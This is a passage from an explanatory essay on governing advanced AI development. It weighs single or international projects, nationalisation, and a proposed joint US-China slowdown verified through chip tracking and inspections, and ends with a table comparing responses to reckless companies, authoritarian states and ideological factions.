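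Merging would also remove the competitors best placed to expose wrongdoing, and bring the remaining project closer to the president. A well-designed project might let many companies adapt and sell its models, or forbid itself from lobbying or buying media companies. But unlike a company with competitors, which has to sell access to survive, a single project could change its policy and stop. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring its own rules once it had enough power.

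Even if the people in charge were kind, a project able to take over the world would leave everyone else dependent on their goodwill. It would also attract ambitious people who wanted to control it. A single project could still be the least bad option, but its supporters should count other people's loss of independence as a harm, even if they expect to use the power well.

An international project could reduce dependence on the leader's intentions by dividing control. Forethought's note on world government recommends a temporary agreement like the one behind Intelsat, which several countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member began with about 61 percent of the votes. It could block a major decision, but to pass one it needed at least another 12.5 percentage points, or about a third of the other members' votes. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect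 in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes.

Intelsat is an encouraging example because the United States gave up some control even though it was far ahead in satellites. But superintelligent AI might enable the leading country to ignore the other members, which satellites didn't enable the United States to do. The other members of an AI project would therefore need more than votes, such as control of data centres on their own territory or of parts needed to make chips.

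Countries that trust neither the US nor China could start their own joint AI project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of mid-sized economies could build frontier models and must do so to protect its members' sovereignty. It estimates that the US controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. This would give members an alternative to depending on the leader, but it might add another competitor to the race.

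Ownership of the AI companies may change regardless of what planners recommend. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040 argues that, once AI dominates politics, the US government might take over the companies. The reader mentions existing legal powers and earlier nationalisations, and doubts that a government would leave superintelligence in private hands if it believed in it.

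Public ownership is a good response to a reckless company if the government is more careful, but it makes matters worse if the head of government wants to seize power. Keeping several projects limits the damage if an ideological faction captures one of them. A shared project is going wrong if one government can appoint and dismiss its head alone, if the voting rules are repeatedly suspended for emergencies, or if members lose access to the best models.

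### Slowing everyone down

Under Plan A, which AI 2040 recommends, the United States and China would slow AI development together. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the agreement could work even if each government expected the other to cheat.

Only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, and nearly all of them depend on one of the two governments or its close partners. The governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check the factories. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of the chips.

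The two countries would move those chips to licensed data centres where each could see what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, the core of the plan is for the governments to also show each other all their AI research. If the agreement broke down, each could disable the other's AI computers but would expect to lose its own in return.

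Companies in both countries would continue to train and sell AI, but only up to a shared limit on capability. The governments would raise that limit together until the mid-2030s, when AI would be about as capable as the best human experts. The governments would then keep the systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. Unlike in a race, a company that took extra precautions would not lose its place to a less careful rival.

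Alexander argues against waiting much longer than 2040. Arms control agreements often collapse, and the last major nuclear treaty between the US and Russia expired in 2026. A country that hid 1.5 percent of the chips might need a little over a decade to develop dangerous AI with them. Secret projects would also become easier as chips and algorithms improved, until a few small computers were enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter agreement, also led by the US and China, that would halt dangerous advances until they could proceed safely.

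Verification doesn't settle what each country should get. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, but that Washington would probably reject those concessions. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American advantage as containment, as it already sees export controls. The plan also lacks a detailed procedure for resolving a dispute over a particular training run. If threats fail, the governments might have little choice but to accept a danger or disable each other's computers.

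Another objection is that Plan A strengthens governments that may themselves be untrustworthy. Mowshowitz quotes Ramez Naam, who accepts that the plan's creators want to prevent authoritarian rule but calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Naam prefers to divide power between governments and private organisations and supports outside audits of AI companies. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies to similar critics that governments can regulate chips without creating an Orwellian state.

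In a world where most work depends on AI, equipment that lets inspectors examine a data centre's activity could reveal a lot about ordinary citizens. Tracking only where chips are is much less intrusive. Plan A includes some privacy protections, but the American and Chinese governments could both drop them without breaking their promises to each other. Citizens would therefore still have to trust both governments, even though the inspections remove the need for the governments to trust each other.

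The plan is meant to limit this danger by spreading power. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its aim of having several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and safely. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo also presents the plan as a way to keep the transition reversible. Buterin sees an advantage in the threat to disable computers, because nobody could use it against others while exempting themselves. These features make rule by one company or country less likely, but they protect less well against several governments cooperating to stay in power.

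Plan A would also be a serious mistake if superintelligence were not coming soon. Buterin is unsure whether it is, and suggests that supporters and sceptics agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an unusually severe pandemic. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would keep such an agreement, since they have reacted little to earlier warning signs.

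A joint slowdown suits reckless companies that would each be more careful if the others were too. It could also work with an authoritarian state that fears losing control of AI and is willing to accept inspections. A faction that regards compromise as betrayal would be much harder to include. The agreement is failing if inspectors can't account for chips, if countries stop sharing research, or if they raise the limit on AI development without good evidence of safety. It would also be failing if police were using the monitoring system against dissidents, even if AI development remained slow.

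### Matching the response to the leader

Planners can combine these responses, but some take much longer to prepare. Employees can raise concerns today, while a court case may take months and equipment for inspecting data centres may take years. The table applies if the leader still depends on other people and outsiders have time to act.

| Response | Reckless company | Authoritarian state | Ideological faction |
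|---|---|---|---|
| Influence from within | Useful while managers will listen | Weak, because the state can punish dissent | Weak, though defectors may warn outsiders |
| Rules and audits | Strong if courts can enforce them | Weak without international inspections | Useful mainly before the faction takes over |
| Spreading access and power | Limits executives' power but may speed up the race | Useful among the state's rivals | Risky, because the faction may get a copy |
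| Changing the number or ownership of projects | Useful if the new owner is more careful | A consortium gives other countries an alternative | Separate projects limit the damage from one capture |
| Slowing everyone down | Strong if its competitors slow down too | Possible if the state fears loss of control and accepts inspections | Unreliable without inspections and severe penalties |
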